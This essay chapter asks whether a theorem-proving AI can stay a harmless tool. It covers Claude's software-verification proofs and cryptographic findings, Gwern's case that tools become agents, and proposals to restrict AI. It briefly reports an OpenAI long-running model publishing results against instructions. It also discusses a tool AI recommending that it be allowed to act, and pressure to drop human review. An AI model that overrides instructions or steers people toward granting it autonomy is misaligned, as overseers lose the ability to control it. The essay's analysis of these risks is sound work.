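A prover could plausibly help everyone at once by making software more secure, and there is now some evidence that it can. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs that 123 open-source libraries, in compiled form, have certain security properties. The project also found bugs that people had missed for years. Proofs like these used to take experts years of work, which made them impractical for most software projects.

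The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try billions of inputs and still miss one that causes a crash, whereas the proofs cover every input up to a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives that limit as 64 MB, which allows more than 2^500,000,000 different inputs, too many to test individually.

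The guarantee is narrower than "123 secure libraries" would suggest. It covers 239 entry points, about two per library, and applies to a mathematical model of one kind of processor and of the Linux operating system. It rules out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, so a calendar library that never crashed but always returned the wrong date could pass. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) says that hearing a system has been formally verified doesn't give him much confidence, because people mean so many different things by it, though he is very optimistic about the field and says that AI has made it mainstream.

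Even so, this is a large practical benefit from proving theorems, and it answers the complaint that a mathematics-only AI could help only mathematicians. It is less clear that such an AI could have done all the work. Proving that a program won't crash takes a formal model of the processor and no knowledge of people, and compiled code has lost most of the names that would reveal what the program is for. A narrow prover could therefore, in principle, write the proofs. But Claude also had to fix some of the bugs before the proofs would go through. A fix is new software that people will run, so the AI's output no longer goes only to a proof checker.

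The 3SUM result is at the other extreme. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than n². To halve the number of steps, the list would have to contain about 10^376 numbers, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. These figures also overstate the new method's advantage, because they ignore its fixed overhead, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous.

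They give similar improvements for all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. The exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995. Through known connections between problems, the same algorithm also speeds up many others, including comparing RNA structures and packing items into a limited space. The improvements won't make deliveries faster in practice. They matter because computer scientists had treated these limits as solid and had therefore stopped looking for better methods for many problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams expect that others can improve the exponents, though nobody knows by how much.

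Some theorems are far more useful than others, and their usefulness has little to do with how hard or famous they are. The owners of a theorem-proving AI would therefore have to choose problems for their usefulness, and they might choose badly.

### Is mathematics harmless?

Some useful theorems would also help criminals. Encryption depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve, so a proof that one of them is easier than people thought could help someone break it. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* openly proposes using the prover this way, even though the plan is meant to make the world safe with a harmless AI. Once the new intelligence agency exists, the prover's first job would be to attack the most widely used ciphers, and another would be to find unknown flaws in software that the agency could use to break into computers.

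The possibility became real in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that researchers working with Claude significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use.

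The second case went further. In November, Anthropic sent outside experts results on lattice cryptography, which is the basis of several new American encryption standards. The most important result was a faster quantum attack on the type of lattice those standards use. However, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that, against the current standards, the attack needs far more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. The new attack does change how quickly security grows as keys get longer.

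An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose an attack on a key of length n takes 2^n steps, so doubling the length from 1,024 to 2,048 squares the attacker's work. If somebody finds a method that takes n^(log₂ n) steps instead, the same doubling multiplies the work by only about two million. A defender who had counted on longer keys would then need another remedy.

NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that three independent researchers confirmed the attack and that experts see no immediate risk to the public. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for a less efficient type of lattice. The review group welcomed the work and advised people to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can, and combine schemes based on different mathematics.

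A one-bit output would warn defenders of such results without giving criminals a method. But cryptographers could judge the November attack to be far from practical only because they could read it. A bare "yes" might have caused a panic, or an expensive rush to replace standards that were still sound. Sharing the details with a small group of experts first, as Cryptography Incident Review Group says Anthropic did two weeks before its statement, seems a better compromise, although it depends entirely on the owner's judgement.

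Mathematics can also make AI more powerful. Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), so a faster way to multiply them would speed up training and use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists faster matrix multiplication and better chip circuits among the things AI systems have already found. The 3SUM algorithm is a method for computing selected entries of a matrix product. It also removed the main reason to think people couldn't improve certain methods for updating attention, the operation by which a language model weighs the parts of its input. This may encourage someone to look for a faster method, though it doesn't provide one.

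A prover that worked only on algebra could therefore speed up the development of systems with much wider reach, without wanting to or knowing that it had. Its design would not be at fault, because people would have asked for an algebraic identity, checked the proof and used the result to build those systems.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Even if a restricted AI is useful, its owners will want it to do more. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the fullest version of this argument. Despite the title, the pressure comes from the people who build and buy the tools, and the essay gives two reasons for it.

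The economic reason is that people want results, and advice is only a means to them. A driver wants to arrive, and a list of routes is second best. An investor would rather have the profit than an excellent tip that is good for a few microseconds. Keeping a person between the AI's answer and the action also costs time, and as the AI gets faster, that person accounts for more and more of the delay. Suppose a job takes an AI nine hours and a human reviewer one hour:

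| AI's share of the job | Human review | Total | Speed-up from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | 1.1 times |
| 54 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 54 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 5.4 minutes | 1 hour | about 1 hour 5 minutes | 12 times |

At first the owner gains little by dropping the review and would probably keep it. After two tenfold improvements in the AI, a competitor who drops the review finishes twelve jobs in the time the owner takes to finish one.

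The reviewer may also stop being much use. Gwern's best example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people had little to do except prepare openings. Chess is a closed game with a definite winner, so this would probably happen more slowly to a doctor or a judge.

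Genewein and colleagues expect the same pressure across the economy. They estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. If that continues, computing work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Tasks that still required people would then become bottlenecks, and the incentive to automate them would rise. They caution that newer models may need much more computing power and that companies may spend a large part of what they have on research. But the direction seems hard to dispute. It also means that a very large number of people would later have to respect a restriction that only a few rich companies must respect today.

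Gwern's second reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose data that fills gaps in what they know instead of learning only from a fixed set. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a material melts, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If each test is halfway between the highest temperature known to be too low and the lowest known to be too high, ten tests are enough. Picking temperatures at random would take about a thousand. Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of machine learning, from deciding which part of a picture to examine to designing the network. AlphaGo, for example, reached professional strength by predicting human moves, and became superhuman only when it played against itself.

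Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are never worse than tools. An agent can decline to act and only answer questions, so it can do anything a tool can. This holds for an ideal agent with enough data, but a real one has to learn when not to act. OpenAI's long-running model hadn't learned this well enough and published its results against instructions.

The argument about learning is also weaker against a mathematics-only AI, because most of the actions on Gwern's list happen inside the computer. Choosing which part of a picture to examine doesn't let a program rent servers, and neither does playing Go against itself, as AlphaGo did. AlphaProof also learned by trial and error, in a formal language. A prover can thus get nearly all the benefits of acting while its actions remain steps in proofs. The economic argument is weaker here too, since a program can check each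 proof without a person's involvement. The pressure to let the AI do more returns when somebody wants to use the theorem and would like the prover to write the software, file the patent or run the trial.

*Tools want to become agents*, a forum post in the spirit of Armstrong's argument about satisficers, adds that a tool AI might recommend being allowed to act as an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand, the most effective of those resources may be the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool could arrive at this recommendation just by comparing plans accurately, without any ambition to act. A careful user could ask for plans that leave the AI out, but would then be choosing a plan that the tool ranks lower each time.

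*Aren't AIs just tools?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI laboratories are making their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. It also argues that engineers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. The first claim is plainly true of the market in 2026. The second fits OpenAI's experience with long-running models, but it doesn't fit the models that worked for long periods and still stopped when a verified operator told them to.

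### A tool that stayed a tool

AlphaFold is the best counterexample to Gwern's argument. Google DeepMind's program predicts the shape a protein will fold into from its sequence of building blocks. It has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It doesn't order chemicals or choose what to study, and nobody has found that doing so would improve its predictions.

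Several features of the problem made this possible. Biologists had spent decades measuring protein shapes in the laboratory, which gave the program a large set of correct answers to learn from. Its predictions are useful as they stand. The next step is usually an experiment lasting weeks or months, so an hour of review by a scientist adds little delay. In the table above, that review would be a tiny part of the total time however fast the program became.

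Drexler expected many fields to be like this, and Gwern lists his *Reframing Superintelligence* as the opposing view. *Reframing Superintelligence* predicts that narrow tools will beat agents because they cost less, even though agents have real advantages. So far both have been partly right. Specialised programs have kept their place where data are plentiful and the question stays the same, while general-purpose agents have quickly taken over jobs that involve reading instructions, using software and coping with surprises. An agent can also run a specialised tool such as AlphaFold as one step of a project, in which case the tool is as safe as the agent using it.

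In mathematics, either specialised or general AI could have come out ahead. Proof checkers provide perfect feedback, and in 2024 AlphaProof made the specialised route look promising. Two years later, a general-purpose model settled the Riemann hypothesis. A company that already has such a model saves little by building a separate prover, and would do so only if it valued the restriction for its own sake or if somebody required it.

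### Proposals to hold the line

Proposals for requiring it come from campaigners, from one large company and from the authors of draft treaties.

The most detailed case for tool AI is *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. He thinks people could get most of the benefits of AI from systems that lack at least one of the three. He wants governments to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a model, enforce the caps partly through security features in the chips, and make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable for harm.

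Microsoft's version is voluntary. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of its AI division, announced that it would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that work on particular problems, within limits and under human control. His examples included medical diagnosis and clean energy, but also an AI companion for everyone, which is hard to describe as a narrow job.

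MIRI's researchers published a draft treaty the same month. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 calculations, require tracking of advanced chips, and restrict research into more efficient AI methods. An international body could grant exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

The three would treat a model like Claude very differently if its owners announced that from now on it would only prove theorems:

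| Proposal | What it restricts | Who would check | A general-purpose model that only proves theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's tool AI | The combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, along with computing power | Governments and courts, with help from the chips | Still general and intelligent, so its class depends on how much it does alone |
| Humanist superintelligence | How far Microsoft's own systems range and act alone | Microsoft | Probably acceptable, since the work is specific and people are in charge |
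| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above a fixed size, and some research | An international body with inspectors | Over the limit because of its training, unless the body grants an exception |

Only the draft treaty's limits depend mainly on how a system is made. That fits the evidence on what narrow jobs do and don't change about a model. Training is also the easiest thing to measure, because large runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The serious drawback is that the treaty would rule out training anything like the models people now use every day, though it would easily allow AlphaFold. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 20 times the permitted computing power in 2023.

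Aguirre's test is closer to what makes a system dangerous, but it is harder to apply. Claude had a lot of autonomy for a tool when it ran its own team of subagents on the Riemann hypothesis, but the same model would have much less if it answered one question at a time. An inspector could approve the question-answering version, and a customer could then connect it to a short program that feeds its answers back as new instructions.

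Microsoft's approach would allow the most useful products but restricts AI the least, because a product built for one domain can still use a general-purpose model. The diagnostic system that the company presented in 2025 got its best results by coordinating queries to o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Calling such a system domain-specific describes its job rather than the abilities of the model inside it.

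As of late 2026, none of the three is binding. Aguirre's caps and the draft treaty are still proposals. The Future of Life Institute has gathered support for a broader demand, a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists widely agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Microsoft says it follows its policy, but it could drop the policy if a less restricted rival began to take its customers.

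Any fixed cap on computing power would also weaken with time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that AI algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, with some estimates nearer six times. Suppose training a dangerous system would take 100 times the computing power the cap allows. Developers could train an equally capable system within the cap after a little over four years at the threefold rate, or about two and a half years at the sixfold rate.

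The draft treaty restricts research into better algorithms for this reason, and some of that research is mathematics. A prover searching for faster ways to multiply matrices would be a narrow system doing pure algebra, but it might also be doing prohibited research. Inspectors would have to tell such theorems from harmless ones in advance, which would be difficult. The 3SUM algorithm, for example, relies on an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, and nobody found this use for it until 45 years later, with Claude's help.
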